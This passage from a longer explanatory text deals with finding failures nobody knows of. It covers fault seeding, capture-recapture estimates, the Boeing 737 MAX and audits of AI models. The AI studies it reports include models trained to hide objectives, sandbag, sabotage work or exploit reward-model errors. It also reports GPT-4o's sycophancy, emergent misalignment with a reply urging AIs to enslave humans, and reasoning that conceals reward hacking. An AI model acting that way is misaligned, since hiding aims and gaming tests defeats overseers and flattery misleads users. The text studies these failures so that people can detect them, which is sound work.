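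Barrett and colleagues also tried to quantify confidence in a fragment of the cyber argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to about 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 100 components would need 99.95 per cent confidence in each. They doubt that developers can reach such levels when the components involve judgements about the future, though separate lines of argument for the same claim might help. The calculation also leaves out any component that is missing from the argument.

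They recommend that developers assess confidence with a systematic method such as Assurance 2.0, even though the numbers are hard to justify, and that the field agree on guidelines for doing so. They also want people outside the company to search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

An outside team did this for a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

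In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers describe about three months of part-time work. They praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but they couldn't establish what it covered. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", and it was unclear whether the "system" included the tools and memory around the model. "Internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

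DeepMind considered three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions. The reviewers call these a useful start but note that "no completeness argument is provided" and that DeepMind gives no sign of having followed a recognised method of hazard analysis. They think the tests moderately support the claim that the model lacked the abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that it would lack them in actual use.

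The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing such harm. The reviewers cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without any stealth. Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

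DeepMind could reply that both were accidents and that its argument was about scheming. Much of its text is limited to scheming, but the main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, is much broader. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to that claim's assumption about oversight, though it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research.

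The reviewers' own list of doubts also had gaps. At the end of the project, they went back to the notes from their first reading and found several significant points they had not developed. One was DeepMind's assumption that a model either can scheme or can't, when it might be only partly able to.

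## How much searches find when the answer is known in advance

A developer who plants 20 faults in a program can count how many of them a search misses, which nobody can do for the program's real faults. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM suggested using the share of planted faults that a search finds to estimate how many real faults remain.

### Planted faults

Suppose someone plants 20 faults in a pump's software and hands it to testers who don't know what the faults are. The testers find 15 of them, along with 30 real faults. They have found three-quarters of the planted faults. If they have also found three-quarters of the real ones, the software had 40 real faults, and 10 are left. The general formula for the number of real faults is

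(real faults found) × (planted faults) / (planted faults found)

Twenty is a small sample. At 95 per cent confidence, a search that finds 15 of 20 could have a true success rate from about 51 to 91 per cent, which puts the number of real faults between about 33 and 59. Even finding all 20 wouldn't show that nothing was left, because a search that misses 14 per cent of faults has about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 20.

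The estimate also assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which the testers cannot check from their counts alone. If they find real faults only half as often as planted ones, the 30 they found are 37.5 per cent of the total, so the software had 80 real faults and 50 are left.

Planted faults are often simple, like the reversed conditions that Inozemtseva and Holmes put into Java programs. A developer can make planted faults more realistic by copying them from earlier versions of a program, but somebody has already found all of those faults.

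### The overlap between two reviewers

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, putting it back and counting the marked fish in the next catch. *Capture-recapture* applies the same idea to software by treating each reviewer's list of faults as a catch, so nobody has to plant faults.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If she also found half of all the faults, her 15 imply a total of 30. The two reviewers found 25 between them, so 5 are left. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that this method needs only the number of faults each reviewer found alone (here 10 and 5) and the number both found.

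The method also requires reviewers to work separately and someone to recognise when two reports describe the same fault. The simple formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find any of the faults, which is rarely true. Suppose a program has 20 easy faults and 40 hard ones, and each of two reviewers has a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy fault and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 22 faults, of which 16.6 are found by both, so together they find about 27. The formula then estimates a total of about 29, so the reviewers would think they had nearly finished when about 33 of the 60 faults remained.

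The formula can also overestimate the number of faults. If one reviewer concentrates on timing and the other on units, they might have only two faults in common, and lists of 20 and 15 would then give an estimate of 150.

Statisticians have developed estimators that relax these assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them into four types, by whether they allow for differences in how hard faults are to find and in how good searchers are at finding them. It cites a systematic review in which the three most effective estimators each allowed for one of these differences.

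One of them uses the formula that Böhme borrowed from ecology. If four reviewers find 25 faults, of which 10 appear on only one list and 5 on exactly two, it adds 10²/(2 × 5), or 10, for a total of 35. The simplest version of another, the *jackknife*, adds three-quarters of those 10 faults, for a total of 32.5. But these corrections can't add many faults when the lists give little evidence of them. In the example with 60 faults, Böhme's formula would raise the estimate only from 29 to about 31.

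In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in inspected software documents. They found that no estimator was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the estimates could be much too low. They recommended the jackknife estimator. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) reports that a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors, but that capture-recapture was still more accurate than methods that fit a curve to inspection data.

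Involving more people doesn't solve the problem of faults that hardly anyone encounters. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe an estimator by Bucholz and Laplante that uses reports from users after release. Bucholz and Laplante conceded that it gave no information about defects that go unreported because they rarely appear.

### People against a classifier

Some researchers have asked people to look for errors that a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) makes with high confidence. They call these errors "unknown unknowns", meaning that the classifier's confidence doesn't reveal them, though a person can see at a glance that a label is wrong.

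Joshua Attenberg, Panagiotis Ipeirotis and Foster Provost turned the search into a game called Beat the Machine, which paid people more for an example the further off the classifier was about it. Players found more errors than standard checks did, and many more of the errors that the classifier made with confidence. The errors also tended to fall into coherent groups that the classifier had missed completely.

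Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used a computer to direct the search. It grouped items with similar features, gave a person a few from each group to label, and then gave them more from the groups that had produced errors. Gagan Bansal and Daniel Weld objected in 2018 that this method gave as much credit for the tenth similar error as for the first. They proposed scoring a search by how well the errors it finds cover the range of items the classifier is likely to receive.

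These searches needed no planted faults because people already knew what counted as a wrong label. They found new failing inputs, and sometimes new patterns among them, but every search started from a known type of failure.

### Auditing a model with a secret

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden aim. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. The researchers taught their model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to keep its aim secret. It also began to exploit errors it had been taught about but not trained to exploit.

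Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could examine its internal numbers and training data all found the aim. The fourth team could only send it prompts, and failed. This suggests that access matters, but the test involved only one model and one team with limited access. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the only team to fail would be the one with limited access.

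People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that can replay it as often as researchers like. One agent solved Marks's game in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game.

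A second agent held hundreds of conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. With only ten behaviours tested, this result is compatible with a true success rate between about 35 and 93 per cent.

### Fifty-six models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test. They trained four versions of a model for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

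An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Putting the first words of an answer into the model's mouth, with a second AI writing varied openings | 51.6% |
| Having the model write what a user would say, with a second AI varying the set-up | 53.2% |
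| Having the model continue plain text, with a second AI writing varied texts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent worse. The model altered for honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Petri's summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With them, the agent's correct identifications rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs for a model that gives in to users, but fell from 60 to 37 for one that puts animal welfare first.

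Even good evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. Petri's summaries correctly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. Suppose an auditor has found nine real problems in a new model and treats these rates as the share of problems a search finds. The estimated total is about 18 problems at the first rate and about 41 at the second. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models, so the auditor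 has no good reason to prefer either estimate.

### Counting false alarms

A searcher who calls every model faulty will catch every planted fault, so a fair test also needs models without faults. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave searchers five models. Two underperformed on purpose in some tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

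After 160 person-hours, the searchers had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, the same number they would have got by accusing all five. Taylor and colleagues caution that a single team and so few models can't give a reliable detection rate.

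Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, reported a much better result. A researcher at Anthropic had two hours to judge five models, three of which sometimes sabotaged the company's work. He had about 2,100 test conversations from an automated auditor. He classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening if he had tossed a coin for each.

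On their own, the automated auditor's report and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the damning conversations when it assessed them individually, but they were lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to hide what they were doing, while Taylor's opposing team chose its models to fool the searchers, so the two experiments don't show that one team was better than the other. A high score on planted faults may only mean that the faults were easy to find.

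### What a searcher knows beforehand

Someone has to think of a fault before planting it, so a planted fault is never unknown to everyone. It may still surprise the searchers, but they usually know there is something to look for, and often what sort of thing, so they start with a known unknown.

In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditors were told to look for a hidden preference but not what it was for. A run counted as a success only if the auditor named the specific preference, such as "preference for owls". An auditor who had to consider every possible kind of fault would have had a much harder job. Treutlein's researcher also knew that he was looking for sabotage.

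The results of these experiments are clearer when a search fails. Auditors who can't find a fault they know is there have little reason to trust the same search to find one nobody has suspected, while a success shows they can find faults of roughly that kind.

Some evidence suggests that such searches can find behaviours nobody planted. Anthropic's conversational agent also found a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4, in which the model drifts into spiritual talk during long conversations. But Anthropic can't say what share of Claude's unplanned behaviours the agent found, because no list of them exists.

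Scoring is also harder when a test model has faults of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks their models already had. If all ten of an agent's guesses report one of those quirks, the run counts as a failure, even though the agent may have found a real problem.

### A failure that nobody planted

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported such a surprise. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of examples, 6,000 pieces of code with security holes. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a researcher asks for three philosophical thoughts and the model replies that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. Betley's team called this effect *emergent misalignment*.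 They found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising they would find each. Owain Evans, who led the work, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people hadn't expected the result and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it.

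This survey is useful because it recorded what people expected before they knew the answer. Once people know, they tend to remember being less surprised than they were, as in the experiments Smithson describes. But Evans calls the survey "little", and its respondents judged results already on a list, which is easier than thinking of them. Some safety researchers had also long expected training to have strange effects that nobody could predict. They were right in general, but that expectation wouldn't have led anyone to ask a coding model for its philosophical thoughts.

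An audit with broad questions would probably have caught this failure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares a misalignment rate of 20 per cent in the original work with 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, and suggests that the higher figure partly reflects how they chose the questions. Even at 6 per cent, about 50 answers would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. A test that plants bad coding habits and asks auditors to find them would measure something else, because the auditors would already know to examine the code.

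*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that after models were fine-tuned on harmless examples about aesthetic preferences, 54 of their 918 coherent answers, or 5.9 per cent, counted as misaligned. Another group had earlier found a similar rate, 4 per cent, after training on bad code. The two experiments used different set-ups, but the bad code may not have been necessary to produce misaligned answers, which makes it harder to define what was surprising about the earlier result.

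*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the misalignment rate depends on who judges the answers, what threshold they use and which questions the model is asked. Two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways, and a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. An auditor who reports "the model is misaligned" may therefore have found one failure mode, or may have grouped several under one label without identifying each.

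Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests the idea that training on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues for studying the effect as ordinary generalisation from data rather than attributing a malicious persona to the model.

### Forecasting a known surprise

Evans's team later produced a related failure on purpose. They added 90 harmless-looking facts about a person, such as his favourite soup and composer, to a model's training data. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for 80,000 Hours, writes that the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. A reviewer who checked the facts one at a time would have found nothing wrong, because they were dangerous only in combination.

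Sheshadri and colleagues now list emergent misalignment among the behaviours that researchers build into test models. A set of planted faults can therefore come to include faults that once surprised researchers, and a method that finds them today might not have found them before anyone knew what they looked like. A stricter test would run an audit designed before February 2025, unchanged, on the model trained on insecure code.

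*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether anyone can predict such failures from the training data. Each of the roughly 5,000 questions specifies a model, a set of training examples and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster estimates the probability that the training will make that failure substantially more common. The researchers then train the model and check whether it did.

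More than a year after Betley's discovery, leading AI models were poor at predicting when the failure would appear. They were scored on pairs of cases, one in which the failure appeared and one in which it didn't. Models that read only the question and a sample of the data gave the first case a higher probability of failure in 48 to 65 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50.

Chen and colleagues got 80 per cent with a system that combines four pieces of information:

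- how strongly the data pushes a model towards the failure in question
- how strongly it pushes a model towards any kind of misbehaviour
- how often that failure appeared in earlier training runs
- how often the model misbehaved in that way before training

The researchers tested it on five models stronger than any it had learned from, and on new training data. The new training data accounted for most of the result, which fits the finding that narrow training can have broad effects.

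The failures came from multiple-choice tests, which may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation. When the researchers used the system to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice tests but showed little benefit in conversations with Petri. Every question also names one of 16 failure modes that the researchers chose beforehand, so a forecaster could answer every question correctly without having to think of any other failure mode.

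## Which party knows: designers, the system or outsiders

Researchers who plant a fault know what it looks like, so they can tell whether a search has found it. Ordinary testers don't know in advance what the faults are. They can run a program on an input that makes it fail and still miss the failure, unless someone recognizes that the output is wrong or they have a rule for detecting it.

### Telling that an output is wrong

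Testers call whatever makes that judgement an *oracle*. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right output is too difficult in practice. This is common, since people often write a program because they don't know the answer.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates the problem with a function that says whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it returns "false", which is correct, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. A tester who thinks every fourth year is a leap year would report a bug that isn't there. If the programmer has the same mistaken belief, the function will return "true" and the tester will accept it, missing the fault despite having chosen the right input to test.

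Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, compare real oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is acceptable, so an unsound one lets failures through. It is *complete* if it accepts everything acceptable, so an incomplete one raises false alarms. They say that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

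A tester can find key bounce by comparing a pump's flow with the doctor's prescription, but will miss it in the same run if they compare the flow only with the rate in the controller's memory.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications by where the oracle comes from. In 317 it was a formal specification, and in 245 testers derived it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 relied on obvious failures such as crashes, and 56 dealt with the lack of an automatic oracle. Each source misses some failures. Key bounce doesn't cause a crash, and a comparison with last year's pump won't reveal it if that pump had the same keypad.

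One way to derive an oracle is *metamorphic testing*, which checks a relationship between outputs. For example, a pump running at 10 millilitres an hour for two hours should deliver the same volume as it does at 20 millilitres an hour for one hour. A tester can check this without knowing the right volume, but a pump that always delivers half the dose will pass the test.

When none of these is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows what users expect. People disagree about what users expect, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a system has a single true oracle. For practical purposes, it suggests letting the person who wrote a code change judge whether a test result is acceptable. This allows everyday work to continue, but the final judgment is made by the person whose assumptions went into the change.

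### Knowledge held in pieces

Sometimes no single person knows about a failure, but several people together know enough to work it out. Logicians call this *distributed knowledge*, or pooled knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a statement if the statement is true in every possibility that no member can rule out.

Suppose a pump's designer knows that the keypad filter ignores repeated signals for 5 milliseconds, and the company that makes the keys knows that their contacts can bounce for up to 20 milliseconds. The table shows what would happen with these figures and two alternatives.

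| | Contacts settle within 1 ms | Contacts bounce for up to 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter ignores repeats for 5 ms | No fault | A bounce can register as a second press |
| Filter ignores repeats for 25 ms | No fault | No fault |

The designer can rule out the bottom row, and the supplier can rule out the left column. Each still thinks the keypad may be fine, but together they have ruled out every cell except the one with the fault.

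The definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will put the facts together. A designer who has never thought about bouncing contacts has no reason to ask the supplier about them, and the supplier may not know that the filter exists. In the logic of ignorance, an outsider can notice that the designer has overlooked the question, but she still needs the supplier's figure. If the supplier has never measured the bounce, both cells in the top row remain possible even if everyone shares what they know.

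### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. Boeing had added a program called MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On both flights that sensor was faulty, which led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

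The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), its report, describes what people knew at Boeing and at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft. The table covers the period before the first crash and includes some details from press accounts of the investigations.

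| Fact | People at Boeing | People at the FAA | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Some knew | Not told | Not told |
| A redesign in March 2016 gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed | Senior managers approved it | Some flight-test staff knew, but certification engineers did not | Largely unaware that MCAS existed |
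| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet | Some knew | Not told | Not told |

Four of the Boeing employees who knew about the 2012 test were authorised representatives, who check designs on the FAA's behalf. The investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing wasn't required to share the result, although federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. In 2015, one representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016, one raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data but didn't tell the FAA.

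Boeing had a reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. Minutes from June 2013 record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing mentioned the software to the FAA at meetings in 2012 and 2013 without emphasising it. Hours after managers approved the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

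Knowledge was also divided inside each organisation. According to Courthouse News, the transport department's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change to MCAS, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. Several certification engineers told him that they first saw a full picture of how MCAS worked in January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The House investigators concluded that Boeing's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Boeing could therefore know the facts without any one person there having put them together.

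A pilot had one of the most useful pieces of information. On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, MCAS pushed down the nose of the same aircraft on a flight to Jakarta. An extra pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the tail's motor. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times without knowing that the switches had worked.

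People at Boeing had most of the facts needed to predict the danger: MCAS depended on one sensor, a pilot might respond too slowly, and the redesign had made the program more powerful. Predicting it was partly a matter of combining what different people knew, but at least one representative had already asked the right question outright. Telling the FAA's engineers would have helped mainly because they had less reason than Boeing to worry about the schedule.

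The case looks clearer now than it did then, because the investigators, who were Democratic congressional staff, had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two crashes to explain. The 2012 test also came before the redesign, so it didn't show how pilots would handle the final version. Still, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process but ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, so people can complete every required step without bringing together what they know.

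Boeing and the FAA already knew about the problem that caused the second crash. After the first, Boeing told airlines about MCAS, and in December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that leaving it uncorrected would lead to about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it three days after the second crash, in Ethiopia.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

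In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

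OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' unease alone was enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The company writes that "we" made the decision, without naming the people or team responsible.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

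Sycophancy was a known risk at OpenAI. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company could have asked whether this particular update was sycophantic, but it didn't.

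The A/B test also relied on a poor oracle, because users who enjoy flattery will give it a thumbs-up, which makes their approval an unsound test for sycophancy. Asking more users the same question would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback in training. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later suggested, still tentatively, that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

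The testers' unease was better evidence, but they didn't yet know the failure mode. "Slightly off" doesn't identify the problem, and cautious testers may say it about many harmless updates. OpenAI hasn't published their comments, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was. The company now promises to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence is qualitative. The tests will cover this failure, but OpenAI may again first learn of the next one through a vague complaint.

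### What it means for a system to know

A pump may hold information about its own failures even though it has no beliefs. In one practical sense, a system "knows" of a failure mode if something in its internal states or reports reliably differs between cases where it fails and cases where it doesn't.

A system can store evidence of a failure without reporting it. If a pump stores the time of every key press, a bounce will appear as two presses a few milliseconds apart, much faster than a finger can manage. The timing distinguishes a bounce from a deliberate double press. But if the software never checks the timing, the pump's alarms and logs will be the same in both cases, and the nurse won't learn of the bounce from them.

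When one sensor failed on the 737 MAX, its reading differed from the other's, so the aircraft had the information needed to detect the fault. But the warning meant to report this difference didn't work on about four-fifths of the fleet, according to Business Jet Traveler.

False alarms matter here, as they do in a search for planted faults. Anyone who claims that a system can detect its own flaws needs two figures: the share of its failures that it reports and the share of sound cases that it wrongly reports as failures.

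### Eliciting latent knowledge

Engineers can read a pump's memory because they decided what each part of it means, but no one chose the meanings of the numbers inside a neural network. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center asked how to get a network to report what it has learned when people can't check the answer.

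One example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a network that predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, people who watch the video will still see a diamond. But to predict the picture correctly, the network may have to represent the theft and the photograph.

The obvious solution is to train a second part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the right answers for cases they understand. But two quite different reporters would do equally well in training:

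- A *direct translator* answers according to what the network represents as true.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

As long as people judge the training cases correctly, the two give identical answers. They differ when the thief uses the photograph, and nobody can give reliable answers when everyone is fooled. The tester who could try only 0 and 2 on the doubling routine had the same problem, because x² and 2x are equal for both numbers.

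Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. For each, they described a possible network for which training would still produce the human simulator. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show that this will happen in practice.

Experiments suggest that training on easy cases can sometimes be enough. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained a *probe*, a simple formula applied to a network's internal numbers, to pick out true statements. On a standard measure of how well a method separates true from false, the best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the model's truthful and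 untruthful answers, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train it. The researchers knew the right answers, though, and they trained the errors into models that could already answer correctly, which matters because a probe can't recover something the network never represented.

### Whether models can describe their own flaws

A developer would find it easier to ask the model itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. A model trained to choose risky gambles described its attitude to risk as "bold", and one trained to write code with security holes described its code as insecure. Some models could also tell that they had a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, but by default they couldn't state the trigger. A developer who learned of a backdoor this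 way would still have to find what triggers it.

Models are much less reliable at reporting why they gave a particular answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where the models could score well by exploiting a flaw in the marking. The models exploited the flaw on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. The researchers read the models' reasoning and didn't question them afterwards, so a missing mention isn't a denial. But a person who relied on that reasoning to find the flaw would usually have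 missed it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested reports about internal states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal numbers and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms. Such a report is therefore worth investigating, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

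OpenAI has tried training models to report their own misbehaviour. After answering, a version of GPT-5 wrote a separate "confession" in which it stated whether it had followed its instructions. The researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting misbehaviour didn't reduce the score for the answer. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

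That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it failed to confess to about 9 per cent of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in a fifth, 22 per cent. OpenAI attributed most of the errors to confusion, often over ambiguous requests, rather than deceit. This limits the use of confessions for finding unknown failures, because a model can confess to breaking an instruction only if it recognises that it has broken it.

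False confessions are also a problem, and in the AuditBench experiments they wasted the investigating agent's time. A developer can't rule out that a model someone else built was trained not to confess, as the AuditBench models were.

On this evidence, a model's account of itself is useful for identifying possible failures to investigate, but it is a poor basis for claiming that all of them have been found, since even the models that gave informative answers left out a great deal.

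### What sharing can reveal

Some failures become known as soon as one person tells another. The nurse who has seen 10 turn into 100 only needs to phone the manufacturer. The Lion Air captain needed to mention the switches in the log, and Boeing could have sent the FAA its 2012 test result. None of this required new research, but someone had to think the information was worth passing on, and some people at Boeing had reasons not to share it.

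When different people hold pieces of the knowledge, someone must also combine them. The filter designer and the key supplier could exchange complete files and still overlook the fault if nobody compared 5 milliseconds with 20. Comparing two facts is easy, but 1,000 facts make 499,500 pairs, most of them irrelevant. It helps to give one person the job of asking how the parts interact. The FAA's engineers gained that kind of overview of MCAS only through their own review, months after the aircraft had entered service and crashed.

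If the only record is inside a machine, somebody must be able to read it before it can be shared. Engineers can read a pump's key timings as soon as they think to look. For a neural network, they may need a probe or a truthful report, and they can't fully check either in the cases where people are fooled.

Sharing information doesn't settle disagreements about what counts as a failure. A user who likes flattery and a tester who finds it worrying can read the same conversation and reach different conclusions, so OpenAI had to decide whose judgement would count.

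Other failures remain unknown because nobody knows any part of them. Before anyone had measured how much nitroglycerin a plastic tube absorbs, every nurse, chemist and pump designer could have met and, at best, suspected a problem. No one had seen the malicious answers of the model Betley's team trained on insecure code until the team questioned it. People can discover such failures only by running a new experiment or waiting for them to happen.

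## What the law expects a producer to know

When an unknown fault in a pump injures a patient, a court may have to decide whether the producer should pay. If that depended only on what the producer knew, producers would have a reason not to look for faults. Judges and legislators therefore decide what a producer in that position ought to have known, and treat the producer as if it had known.

### Foreseeable harm and undiscoverable defects

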